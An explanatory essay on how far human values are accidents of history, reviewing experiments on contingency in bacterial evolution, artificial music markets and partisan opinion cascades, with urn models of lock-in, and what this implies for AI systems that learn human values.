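# How far human values are accidents of history, and what that means for AI that learns them

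## What would it mean for human values to be accidents of history?

Historical contingency is the degree to which an outcome could have been different had earlier events gone differently. Historians argue over how contingent wars and revolutions were, and biologists argue over how contingent species are. The same question applies to human values. If human history started again from the same point some thousands of years ago, would people end up condemning the same acts and caring about the same things as they do now? If so, human values are close to a fixed fact about the species. If not, present values are partly an accident, one of several results that humans could have reached.

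The question matters in practice to people who build AI because of value learning, a long-standing proposal in AI safety to build systems that infer what people value and act on it, instead of following a fixed list of goals. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the usual argument that small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among very many, given data. In the ambitious version, the system learns a utility function (a scoring of outcomes by how good they are) from human behaviour and then maximizes it. But the data come from one history, so the system can't learn from them which values would have appeared in every rerun of history and which appeared only in this one.

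Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?* raised the same problem for a single person. One objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so placing someone in many simulated lives would never yield one consistent utility function. Another thought that reading the same moral writers in a different order might have led to different convictions. One proposed reply was to learn from the person as they are today. That makes the problem tractable, but the commenters admitted that this starting point is somewhat arbitrary, and the same is true of starting from humanity as it is today.

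### What the system is supposed to learn

The value-learning target is what the system is meant to learn. It could be people's present preferences, the principles they endorse, or the views they would reach on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target of the last kind in 2004, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. Whichever target designers pick, they also have to combine what they learn from many people into one collective result, the aggregated values.

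Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, split the task of aligning AI with human values into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on that target. They tried the first two steps on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using deliberately divisive prompts such as a request for advice about abortion, and 89 percent of the participants thought the result was fair. This is good evidence that people shaped by our history accept the outcome, but people shaped by another history might have accepted a different one just as readily.

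"Values" also covers several things that history may have shaped to different degrees. Opinions are views on particular issues, norms are shared rules of conduct, and value priorities are rankings of broad goals such as security or benevolence. Klingefjord and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their abortion example. A person may favour a certain policy, follow the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader", and care about authority and tradition. A rerun of history could change which policies people favour but leave their priorities the same. It could also change their priorities but leave their norms the same, since two societies might both forbid theft while ranking security and benevolence in opposite orders. We would need evidence to conclude that priorities are more stable than opinions or norms.

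### Replaying the tape

The standard picture of a rerun comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything afterwards, and letting it run again. He expected the second run to look nothing like the first. His main case was the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils more than 500 million years old that preserves many kinds of animal, few of which seem to have left descendants. Pikaia, an early relative and possibly an ancestor of the vertebrates, survived. Gould suspected that survival had depended more on luck than on competitive ability, so in a rerun Pikaia might die out, and humans would then never appear.

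The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, separated two claims in Gould's writing. The first, unpredictability, is that the same start can lead to different outcomes, and the second, causal dependence, is that the outcome depends on which earlier events occurred. Life in water explains why whales and fish both lack legs, but whales still have the remnants of a pelvis because they descend from four-legged animals.

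A process can be unpredictable without depending on its past, as with a coin toss, which isn't affected by the toss before it. It can also depend on its past and still be predictable. The time a clock shows tomorrow, for example, depends on how someone set it today. Beatty notes that writers on the philosophy of history often combine unpredictability with dependence on the past, treating earlier events as necessary for the outcome but not enough to guarantee it.

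A determinist will object that an identical start must give an identical result, which makes the experiment trivial. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers raises this objection in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, and considers several repairs, including letting the starting points differ in ways no human observer could detect. Beatty objects to this kind of repair in a blog essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*. He argues that altering the start by hand doesn't explain how the difference arose, and so hides the question of whether luck was involved. This dispute matters less for values than it seems to, because if a difference too small for anyone alive at the time to notice could have given a society different morals, then its morals were an accident in the sense that should worry a designer of AI.

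Gould denied convergence, in which different starting points or histories lead to the same outcome. Beatty pictures a marble in a bowl. Wherever it is released inside the rim, it comes to rest at the bottom, so its final position doesn't show where it started. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a state towards which a process moves from many starting points. A rule against killing members of one's own group may be an attractor for human societies, since a society without one would have trouble lasting. A rule about which animals are unclean to eat seems less likely to be one.

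Contingency is different from change over time. Values can change enormously in three centuries without being contingent, if they would have changed the same way in every rerun of history. They can also be contingent despite holding steady for a thousand years, if another run would never have produced them. This distinction affects what researchers need to measure. *Worldwide divergence of values*, which compares surveys from 76 countries, tracks how far apart the countries' averages are at each date, because a rise or fall in the average would not show whether countries were growing more alike.

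The answer also depends on what the rerun of history holds fixed. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that human values depend on both biological and cultural accidents. Human empathy may have begun when ancestral primates used their own brains as a template for predicting other primates, and a differently built animal might never have acquired it. The cultural accidents are the arguments, religions and experiences that shaped a society's ideas. Someone could accept the biological claim and still think that any human society, given time, would arrive at much the same morality. Asking whether values are accidents of history means keeping the species fixed and rerunning only the culture.

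### How much of the variation lies between reruns

Contingency comes in degrees, so we need a way to measure it. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) discusses F<sub>ST</sub>, a measure that researchers who study culture have borrowed from population genetics. F<sub>ST</sub> is the variance between groups as a share of the total variance. When it is near 0, each group varies about as much as the whole population. When it is near 1, almost everyone within a group is alike, and nearly all the differences are between groups. If we treat reruns of history as the groups, F<sub>ST</sub> is the share of all variation that lies between reruns.

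For a yes-or-no question the arithmetic is short. Let *m* be the average support for a norm across all the reruns, written as a fraction. The total variance is *m*(1 − *m*). The variance between reruns is the average squared distance of each rerun from *m*. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the share. Here are three invented cases, each with four reruns of equal size:

| Support for the norm in four reruns | Average | Share of variation between reruns |
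|---|---|---|
| 58, 60, 60, 62 percent | 60 percent | 0.08 percent |
| 20, 45, 85, 90 percent | 60 percent | 35 percent |
| 45, 45, 55, 55 percent | 50 percent | 1 percent |

In the top row, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the variance between reruns is only 0.0002. People disagree about the norm, but in nearly the same proportions in every rerun, so knowing which rerun a person lives in barely helps predict that person's view. In the middle row, the average is the same, but the variance between reruns is 0.08375, about a third of the total. The norm is a minority position in two of those histories and close to universal in the other two. An observer who saw only one rerun from either row couldn't tell which row it came from.

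The bottom row shows why a small value can still matter. One percent is negligible for predicting an individual's view, but the majority view differs between histories, so an AI system that adopted it would learn one rule in half of them and the opposite rule in the other half. Beheim and Bell similarly point out that neither 0.01 nor 0.6 is "large" in itself, because the statistic's meaning depends on a model of what the differences do. For comparison, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites values of 0.10 to 0.20 between countries on the World Values Survey. Countries are not reruns of the same history, though, because they started differently and have influenced one another throughout.

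### Reruns in a flask

Gould regretted that nobody could perform his experiment, but biologists have since performed it many times with microbes. In 1988 Richard Lenski began a long-term experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from a single clone, which have evolved under identical conditions in a glucose medium. Michael Travisano and colleagues (1995) used these populations to measure how much adaptation, chance and history each contributed to evolutionary outcomes.

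Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) describe the design in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. The team took one clone from each of the twelve populations after they had evolved on glucose for 2,000 generations, and founded three new populations from each clone. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations in the same medium, with the sugar maltose in place of glucose. The average improvement across all 36 populations measures adaptation. Populations founded from the same clone started out the same, so differences among them measure chance. Differences among the twelve sets of three, beyond what chance would produce, measure history. The design therefore quantifies both of Beatty's senses, unpredictability as chance and causal dependence as history.

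The twelve clones at first differed greatly in fitness on maltose, meaning how well they grew and competed there, but within 1,000 generations their descendants had converged on similar fitness. In this respect, the maltose flask worked like Beatty's bowl. Travisano's team found that history and chance had a stronger influence on cell size, which is only weakly connected to fitness.

Later experiments showed that this convergence has limits, because adaptation that erases the effects of a short history can fail to erase those of a long one. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) started from four natural strains of *E. coli* that had been separated far longer than Lenski's populations. They evolved 192 populations for 2,000 generations in four media. Chance had little effect, but the old differences between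 strains persisted, and in two of the media they contributed more to final fitness than adaptation did.

The result also depends on what one measures. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) took six related proteins, some of them reconstructed ancestral forms, and evolved each in four separate runs to change which partner molecules it would bind. All 24 runs acquired the binding behaviour the team selected for, but mostly through different changes to the proteins' building blocks. Of 100 such changes, 73 appeared in only one run. On average, two runs from the same starting protein differed in 78 percent of the changes they acquired, and two runs from different starting proteins differed in 92 percent. If human societies behave at all like this, they might all find some way of settling disputes but share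 hardly any of the norms they use to do it.

Calling a value an accident means little without saying from what starting point, because an outcome can become more likely as history unfolds. One of Lenski's twelve populations, after more than 31,000 generations, evolved the ability to live on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally cannot do. None of the other eleven had done so by 65,000 generations. The team had frozen samples of the population, so they could restart it from 16 points in its past. Blount and colleagues report that the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. It looks like a fluke from the original clone, but earlier mutations had made it more likely by generation 20,000. A moral idea could likewise have been unlikely to emerge from the first farming villages but fairly likely to emerge from the world of 1700.

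Bacteria are a poor guide to how contingent human values are. They converge because of natural selection, a strong and steady force for which, Blount and colleagues caution, human history has no clear analogue. The logic of the experimental design still applies, and it shows how little the human record can offer. No one can rerun human history, so all the evidence about the contingency of human values is indirect. As Xie and colleagues set out, a single run from a single starting point provides no information about whether the outcome was inevitable or a fluke. Treating separate societies as separate runs helps somewhat, but it gives several starting points with one run each. Researchers can then detect that outcomes differ, but not whether chance or the different starting points caused the difference. The societies are also not independent, because they have spent much of their past trading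 with, converting and conquering one another. Multiple-worlds experiments, which send similar people into separate groups facing the same choices, supply many runs from one starting point, but the choices they study are much smaller than the ones that make up a morality.

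## What happens when the same kind of crowd chooses again in separate worlds?

The best-known multiple-worlds experiment, reported in Salganik, Dodds and Watts's *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), was about pop songs. Hits sell many times more than the average song, as if they were far better, yet the people paid to spot them in advance usually fail. The researchers suspected that this happens because listeners copy one another, so a song with a small early lead, perhaps due to luck, gains more listeners because of that lead. Since the real music market runs only once, they built a small one on a website called Music Lab and ran many copies of it side by side.

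Two experiments, run one after the other, had 14,341 participants in total, mostly recruited through a website popular with American teenagers. Each participant saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands, chose which ones to play, rated them from one star to five, and could then download them. The experimenters put a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned everyone else at random to one of eight worlds, where participants also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each experiment had about 1,400 people in the independent group and about 700 in each world. Every song started with zero downloads, and the participants didn't know there were other worlds.

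The songs had to be new to everyone. Salganik and colleagues drew about 200 bands from a music-hosting site and removed those that had toured widely or had many visitors to their pages. A college radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the remaining songs. The team also asked participants whether they had heard of three real bands left over from the selection and an invented one called Peter on Fire. About 14 percent said they had heard of Peter on Fire, slightly more than for two of the real bands. Because participants had no history with the songs, popularity in the independent group is a fair measure of intrinsic appeal, meaning how attractive an option is to people who cannot see what others chose.

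In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants who saw the grid had about a 20 percent chance of playing whichever song was then the most popular and a 7 percent chance of playing one of average popularity. For those who saw the sorted column, the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent.

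The gap between hits and flops grew accordingly. The team measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In the first experiment, the coefficient was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds.

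### How far apart the worlds ended

Inequality within a world can't show by itself whether a song's success depended on chance, since the same songs might have become hits everywhere, so the researchers compared the worlds. They calculated each song's market share in each world, which is its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. A song's unpredictability is the average gap between its market shares over all pairs of worlds. Eight worlds give 28 pairs.

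In a made-up example with four worlds, a song wins 1, 2, 2 and 7 percent of downloads. The gaps between the six pairs of worlds are 1, 1, 6, 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 18, so the song's unpredictability is 18 / 6 = 3 points. A second song that wins 3 percent in every world has the same average share but an unpredictability of zero. The unpredictability of a whole experiment is the average over all 48 songs.

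Some unpredictability would appear even if nobody copied anybody, because two groups of 700 people never have exactly the same tastes. To estimate how much, the researchers randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and measured the gaps between the halves. In both experiments the influence worlds differed from one another by clearly more than the random halves did. The stronger popularity signal in the second experiment raised unpredictability by about 50 percent, but this comparison is less secure because Salganik and Watts put the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at about 6 percent.

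Salganik (2008), *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, lists the downloads of "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky in the eight worlds of the first experiment as 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28. The same kind of teenager was offered the same song in each world, but it was downloaded four times as often in the fourth as in the second. Yet its share of all downloads across the eight worlds was 2.8 percent, the same as in the independent group. Averaging over the worlds recovered the song's intrinsic appeal almost exactly, although any single world could have been badly misleading.

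The songs as a whole followed a similar pattern. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of an experiment and found a correlation of 0.93 between two experiments that drew on much the same population. So the crowd's tastes shaped the outcome very reliably on average. But a real society has only one history, like a single world in the experiment. When they tried to predict market shares in a single world of the second experiment, knowing every song's popularity in the independent group reduced the error by only 16 percent compared with guessing that all songs would do equally well.

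The songs that the independent group liked best never did very badly in any world, and the ones it liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a good song might do respectably in one world and dominate the market in another. The songs in the middle had the least predictable ranks. If values work similarly, a rule with very strong appeal would gain followers in nearly every history and a repellent one in hardly any. Accidents of history would matter most for the many rules that people would find tolerable either way.

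Eight worlds are too few to show that something never happens, though. An outcome that occurs in one rerun out of ten has a 43 percent chance of not appearing in any of the eight. The limits that Salganik and colleagues found for the best and worst songs therefore describe what usually happens, and rare reversals could fall outside them.

When the popularity signal was stronger, participants within each world agreed more about which songs were good, but participants in different worlds agreed less. Someone who saw only one world in the second experiment would have seen clear favourites and might reasonably have concluded that its audience had firm tastes. Salganik and colleagues note that experts can easily explain a hit in retrospect and still fail to predict the next one. Similarly, if people came to accept a moral rule partly because others had, near-unanimity about it within our own history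 is weaker evidence of its intrinsic appeal than it looks.

### Other crowds and stranger objects

American teenagers may be unusually keen to follow the crowd. In 2005 Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people, whom they recruited mainly by emailing participants in an unrelated earlier study. This group was older, more male and more international than the teenagers, and its members each listened to about twice as many songs but liked them less. Their tastes overlapped only modestly with the teenagers' tastes, with a correlation of 0.37 between the preferences of the two independent groups.

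In this crowd too, success was more unequal and less predictable where people could see the download counts. But particular songs fared differently. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds but came fifth and sixth in the older crowd's two. Unpredictability also seemed lower than it had been among the teenagers. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because people who sample more songs are less likely to miss a good one. The replication had only two influence worlds, and so only one pair to compare, which makes it better evidence about inequality than about how much results can vary between reruns.

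Another test replaced the songs with pictures of animals that do not exist. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) used an image-generating AI model to blend pairs of animals, such as a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Visitors to a website voted for the ones they liked by "feeding" them. Between April and June 2020, 549 people cast 2,370 votes across sixteen worlds. Only eight of the worlds showed how many votes each animal had.

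The design addressed a weakness in the second music experiment, where the most popular songs were also the easiest to find. Epstein and colleagues cite work by Tad Hogg and Kristina Lerman, who found that an item's position on the page had about twice the effect of social influence. Half of the animal worlds therefore used a scrolling list, and the other half showed all the animals at once in a cluster. Vote counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and the layout had no detectable effect on unpredictability.

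Visitors could also breed and name new animals, so the choices changed over time. This makes the experiment closer to the history of morals than an experiment with a fixed list of songs, since people invent moral ideas as well as choosing among them. In most worlds, visitors came to favour land animals with a head, eyes and a nose. In several others, they moved towards underwater creatures that had none of these, and all of those worlds had visible vote counts.

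This evidence is weaker than the music data. The team planned for 1,000 participants but stopped early when traffic fell short, which left about 34 voters per world. After registering their plan, they also changed how they calculated unpredictability. The divergence in the animals' features was statistically significant on their main measure, borderline on a second and absent on a third. However, the site displayed top-voted animals in every world, so voters were subject to some influence even in the worlds without vote counts. This would tend to shrink the differences the team was looking for.

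### The same issue, with the parties on opposite sides

Liking a song or a shark with feathers is very different from holding an opinion. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test on opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They wanted to explain why certain political views tend to go together. The psychologist Steven Pinker had wondered, for example, why people's beliefs about sex should predict their beliefs about the size of the military. One explanation is that a shared ideology or moral temperament lies behind both beliefs. Macy and colleagues proposed that these combinations might instead be accidents that arose when a few early movers in each party, the first people to choose or state a view where later people could see it, happened to take one side and others followed.

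In the survey version of the experiment, 2,271 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, said whether they agreed with 20 statements on issues that might become controversial in future. The issues included robot lawyers, licensed jurors, a ban on cryptocurrencies and the use of great books. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few fixed opinions. They then divided the participants at random among ten worlds. In eight of them, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats in that world had so far been more likely to agree with it, red if Republicans had been, and purple if the parties were level. In the other two, the independent worlds, the text was always purple.

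The party gap on a statement was the share of Democrats who agreed with it minus the share of Republicans who did. In the independent worlds, the average size of this gap was about 0.1, and no single issue had a gap larger than chance could produce. In the influence worlds, the average size was 0.29 among people who identified strongly with their party and 0.21 among the rest.

On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more in favour in one world was less in favour in another. In one world, for example, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, while the reverse happened in four others. If those larger divides had come from some deeper difference between the parties, the same party should have been more in favour of a given statement in every world. Across all pairs of influence worlds, the party more in favour changed in 49 percent of comparisons,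 about what tossing a coin for each issue in each world would give. In 20 percent of comparisons, the majorities of both parties switched sides.

Which opinions went together was just as accidental. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to disagree that life will be better in a hundred years, while in a third they tended to agree. Across all 190 possible pairs of statements, how strongly two opinions went together in one world explained on average only 3 percent of the variation in another. Yet a participant in any of these worlds could have come up with a plausible philosophy to explain each camp's views.

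To find out what did predict the final party divide on an issue, Macy and colleagues compared it with the divide in the independent worlds, which reflects intrinsic appeal, and with the divide among the first ten people to answer in the same world. They also ran a second version as a game with 2,310 new participants. Players competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement, as judged by a separate survey. They had to pick the best explanation for their party's position, then make their prediction, and then give their own opinion.

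| | Survey version | Game version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the final divide with intrinsic appeal | 0.18 or 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Correlation of the final divide with the first ten movers | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Macy and colleagues give two correlations for intrinsic appeal in the survey version, 0.18 in the main results and 0.43 where they compare the survey with the game, and do not explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, the first ten movers were the better predictor. But the difference changes the estimate of how much was left to luck, because intrinsic appeal would account for about 18 percent of the variation between outcomes at 0.43 and only about 3 percent at 0.18.

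The 0.67 combines the luck of who arrived first with early copying and real differences between the parties. The first ten answers reflected whatever intrinsic appeal the statement had, and they were not independent, because everyone after the first person could see a colour that depended on earlier answers. Still, the figure shows that the outcome was largely visible after ten answers, in worlds that went on to collect more than two hundred.

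In the game, by contrast, intrinsic appeal predicted the outcome better than the early movers did. The researchers had expected the prize to make players copy more. Instead, 38 percent of predictions in the influence worlds went against the trend on display, and players then tended to give opinions in line with their own predictions. Macy and colleagues think the request for an explanation drew attention to the statement's content and away from who had supported it. If they are right, a brief prompt to consider reasons was enough to make history matter less. But the game changed several things at once, and a player working out why Republicans would support something isn't thinking about whether it is right. The result is at most a hint that reflection could reduce contingency.

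### From robot lawyers to moral values

How far these results apply to values depends first on the material the studies used. Both teams deliberately looked for songs and issues on which nobody had a settled view, where early luck should matter most. Macy and colleagues say explicitly that they do not doubt that religious and cultural commitments shape views on matters such as reproductive rights. Their finding is about emerging issues. But every moral controversy was once new, including those on which people now have deep convictions. Someone who meets an issue after the sides have formed may become sincerely convinced of one side without seeing any sign that the sides could have formed the other way round.

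On the other hand, the worlds diverged even though social influence in these experiments was weak, and stronger influence could push them further apart. Salganik and colleagues expected copying to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than on a website showing only a number. The participants in the opinion experiment never met, argued or risked losing a friend. Outside the laboratory, people hear the same message repeatedly from those they trust, and they can suffer for disagreeing.

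However, stronger influence doesn't necessarily make the outcome more a matter of luck. In these experiments, the early movers were whoever happened to log on first. In a society, they are more often priests, party leaders or newspaper owners, whose views may follow from interests that would be much the same if history were rerun. Macy and colleagues mention President Nixon, whose wage and price controls in 1971 led ordinary Republicans to reverse their views on such controls. Whether this was an accident depends on whether another president in the same position would have done the same, which an experiment with random early movers can't test.

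The low stakes matter too. Downloading a mediocre song does no harm, whereas a society that adopts a disastrous rule about property or marriage suffers the consequences, which gives its members a reason to change the rule. Each participant also answered only once, in a single sitting, and had no chance to reconsider. Macy and colleagues checked whether their worlds grew more alike between the first and last third of participants and found no sign of it, but they could not rule out convergence over a longer run. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), by Salganik and Watts, found that the very best songs in a music market eventually recovered after the researchers had misreported their popularity.

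In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the music data by dividing each choice into two steps, playing a song and then downloading it. They found that popularity affected only the first step. If so, the crowd determined which songs people heard, but people judged those songs for themselves. The later data leave some room for doubt, since the older crowd downloaded 19 percent of the songs they played in the influence worlds and 14 percent in the independent group, although those in the influence worlds may simply have played better songs. If the finding also applied to morals, history would mainly affect which ideas people come across and have much less effect on how they judge them, so wider exposure could undo some of the accident.

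The opinion experiment is less reassuring on this point. Its participants did not choose which statements to read, so attention can't explain why they followed their party. They changed their stated agreement, in reply to a question that began by reminding them which party they belonged to. Some may have been expressing loyalty more than belief, but AI systems that learn from what people say they approve of would receive this kind of answer.

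These results also don't directly show what a whole society would value. Macy and colleagues measured the difference between the parties, which can reverse while total support stays the same. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans back a statement in one world, and the reverse is true in another. With equal numbers from each party, overall support is 50 percent in both. A system that pooled everyone's answers would learn the same thing in both worlds, while a system that tried to serve each group according to its own values would learn opposite things. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that history can determine who holds a view, but weaker evidence that it determines how many people do.

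The experiment also held fixed much that a full rerun of history would change. Every world had the same two parties, and every participant arrived with a party identity and an upbringing. The experiment let opinions form again, but not value priorities. A couple of the statements, on obedience and on loyalty to one's group, come close to such priorities, but someone can agree with a statement about obedience without ranking obedience above kindness.

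More recent work suggests that the kind of question matters a lot. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, reanalysed three experiments in which people chose between two options in separate worlds. For each question, they identified the side that was weaker when nobody could see other people's answers, and checked whether it ever finished ahead. In Macy's data, the two sides were the political parties, and on 19 of the 20 issues the party less inclined to support a statement became its stronger supporter in at least one world. (The earlier count of 13 came from comparing the influence worlds with one another.) The weaker answer finished ahead at least once on 13 of 30 trivia questions from an experiment published in 2021. It never did on seven questions that were mostly about taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred.

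The taste questions had moderate to large differences in intrinsic appeal, while most of the political ones had small differences. By that standard, an unlucky start should not keep people from adopting a rule against killing their neighbours, but it could sway a new question on which most people have no strong feelings. Many moral questions fall somewhere between these two, depending on how strongly people would lean one way before hearing from anyone else. That is hard to measure because most people have already heard what others think by the time researchers ask them.

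## When does an early lead last, and when is it corrected?

Some of the accidents in these experiments lasted and others faded. The outcome depends on how strongly each new person responds to earlier choices. The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If each ball stands for a person's choice, each new person picks an option with a probability equal to its current share.

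The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with a probability of two thirds. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls, and the possible counts stay equally likely after any number of draws. The share of red eventually settles, because one more ball barely changes it once the urn holds thousands, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

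*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the general result. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the final share of red, *x*, follows a beta distribution with density proportional to *x*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. With ten of each, the distribution peaks at one half and has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so roughly two thirds of reruns would end with between 39 and 61 percent red. With a hundred of each, the standard deviation is about 0.035. Luck therefore affects the outcome much less if many people have taken a position before the copying starts.

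Copying can also be stronger than proportional. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes urns in which the chance of drawing a colour need not be proportional to its count. If it is proportional to the square of the count, a colour with 20 balls against 10 has an 80 percent chance of being drawn next, compared with 67 percent in Pólya's urn. When copying is strong enough, as it is with squaring, every draw after some point is the same colour, and chance decides which colour that is.

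### One resting point or two

Neither kind of urn allows one option to be more attractive than the other. To include this, Gelastopoulos and colleagues use an influence curve, a graph of the chance that the next person picks option A at each current share of A. On the graph's diagonal, the chance equals the share. Pólya's urn lies on the diagonal everywhere, so nothing pushes its share in either direction. A's share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal and fall where it is below. For example, if 80 percent of people so far have chosen A but the next person has only a 60 percent chance of picking it, A's share tends to fall.

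A share is stable where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, because the process returns to that share after a small disturbance. If there is only one such crossing, every rerun ends at the same share, like the marble in Beatty's bowl. If there are two, early events decide which of the two shares the process settles at.

Lock-in generally means reaching a point after which far fewer outcomes are likely. Gelastopoulos and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a lasting majority in favour of the less appealing option, meaning the one fewer people would choose if both were equally popular. A society that corrects its errors in this sense returns to the option most of its members would have chosen anyway, which could still be morally terrible.

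If people respond smoothly to popularity, lock-in usually requires very strong copying. In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier model each choice as a weighted average of a person's independent judgment and an exaggerated response to the majority. With the settings they use, if 30 percent of people would choose the worse option on their own, a second stable outcome, in which most people choose it, appears only when social information makes up about 73 percent of the weight. If 45 percent would choose it on their own, about 61 percent is enough.

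Yang and Grenier also looked for two outcomes in four published experiments on factual questions. In three, the results of the groups that could see other people's answers fitted a two-peaked distribution better than a single-peaked one. The fourth had only two rounds of revision, and their model predicts that two peaks would not be clear that early.

### The pull of a bare majority

Lock-in becomes much easier if people care about which option is ahead, regardless of the size of its lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call this the marginal majority effect. The influence curve jumps at 50 percent, because an option becomes more attractive when it moves from just behind to just ahead. The researchers prove that lock-in is possible whenever this jump is larger than the difference in appeal between the options.

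Suppose that when two options are tied, the next person picks the better one with a probability of 55 percent, 5 points above an even split. Suppose also that the only thing about popularity that affects people's choices is which option is ahead. Being ahead adds a fixed number of percentage points to an option's chances, and being behind subtracts the same number.

| | Majority pull of 10 points | Majority pull of 3 points |
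|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the better option when it leads | 65 percent | 58 percent |
| Chance of picking the better option when it trails | 45 percent | 52 percent |
| Stable shares for the better option | 65 and 45 percent | 58 percent |

With a pull of 10 points, the better option can trail forever at 45 percent, because 45 percent of newcomers choose it when they see it trailing. With a pull of 3 points, 52 percent of newcomers choose it even when it trails, so its share rises past one half. The pull then favors it, and its share settles at 58 percent. Gelastopoulos and colleagues measure appeal and pull as full gaps, so their difference in appeal is 10 points (55 minus 45), and their jump is 20 points in the first case and 6 in the second.

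The theorem shows only that lock-in has a nonzero probability, but in this example the probability is easy to calculate. Starting from a tie, the better option takes the lead with probability 0.55 and then never loses it with probability 1 − 0.35/0.65, or 0.46. The worse option takes the lead with probability 0.45 and then never loses it with probability 1 − 0.45/0.55, or 0.18. Multiplying each pair gives 0.254 and 0.082, and the ratio of these products means that the better option ends up ahead in about 76 percent of reruns and the worse one in 24 percent. If the worse option starts with a lead of ten people, its chance of finishing ahead rises to about 90 percent.

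Even when correction is certain, it can be slow. With the pull of 3 points, the worse option's lead shrinks by an average of only 4 people per 100 choices. A head start of 100 people would take about 2,500 further choices to disappear, and anyone who looked before then could mistake the lead for a permanent one.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the theorem on the 57 questions in the three experiments they reanalysed. The jump exceeded the difference in appeal on 28 questions, and on 27 of these the less appealing side finished ahead in at least one world. On the other 29 questions, this happened only five times. The results were similar when they used separate parts of the data to estimate the jump and to look for lock-in.

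That is impressive for such a simple rule, but finishing ahead is a loose definition of lock-in. The trivia worlds had only 100 participants each, and the researchers acknowledge that some leads might have disappeared in a longer run. The jump was largest on geometry questions, which required expertise, and smaller on visual puzzles that anyone could attempt. People seem to follow a bare majority most when they don't trust their own judgment. If that carries over to morals, accidental leads should last longest on the moral questions people find confusing.

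### Why most errors might correct themselves

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, one of the researchers behind this theorem, had earlier argued that most accidents of this kind don't last. Many experiments had shown that people are influenced by a popular but inferior option. But in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he points out that the error lasts only if a majority for the worse option produces a majority at least as large among the people who choose next.

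In his example, only 15 percent of people would choose A on their own, but by accident 95 percent of the early choosers pick it. If the next group's choices fall halfway between its own preference and the crowd's, 55 percent of them choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's combined share is 75 percent. A third group that also goes halfway chooses A only 45 percent of the time. The error shrinks even though the crowd strongly influences each new group.

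Van de Rijt then reexamined earlier experiments, comparing how popular the worse option looked with how often people chose it. The most famous are Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, in which participants had to say which of three lines matched another line after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors 37 percent of the time when the actors were unanimous, but only 9 percent of the time when one person in the group gave the right answer. A population that behaved this way would quickly return to the right answer, although psychologists often cite the study as evidence of how easily people conform.

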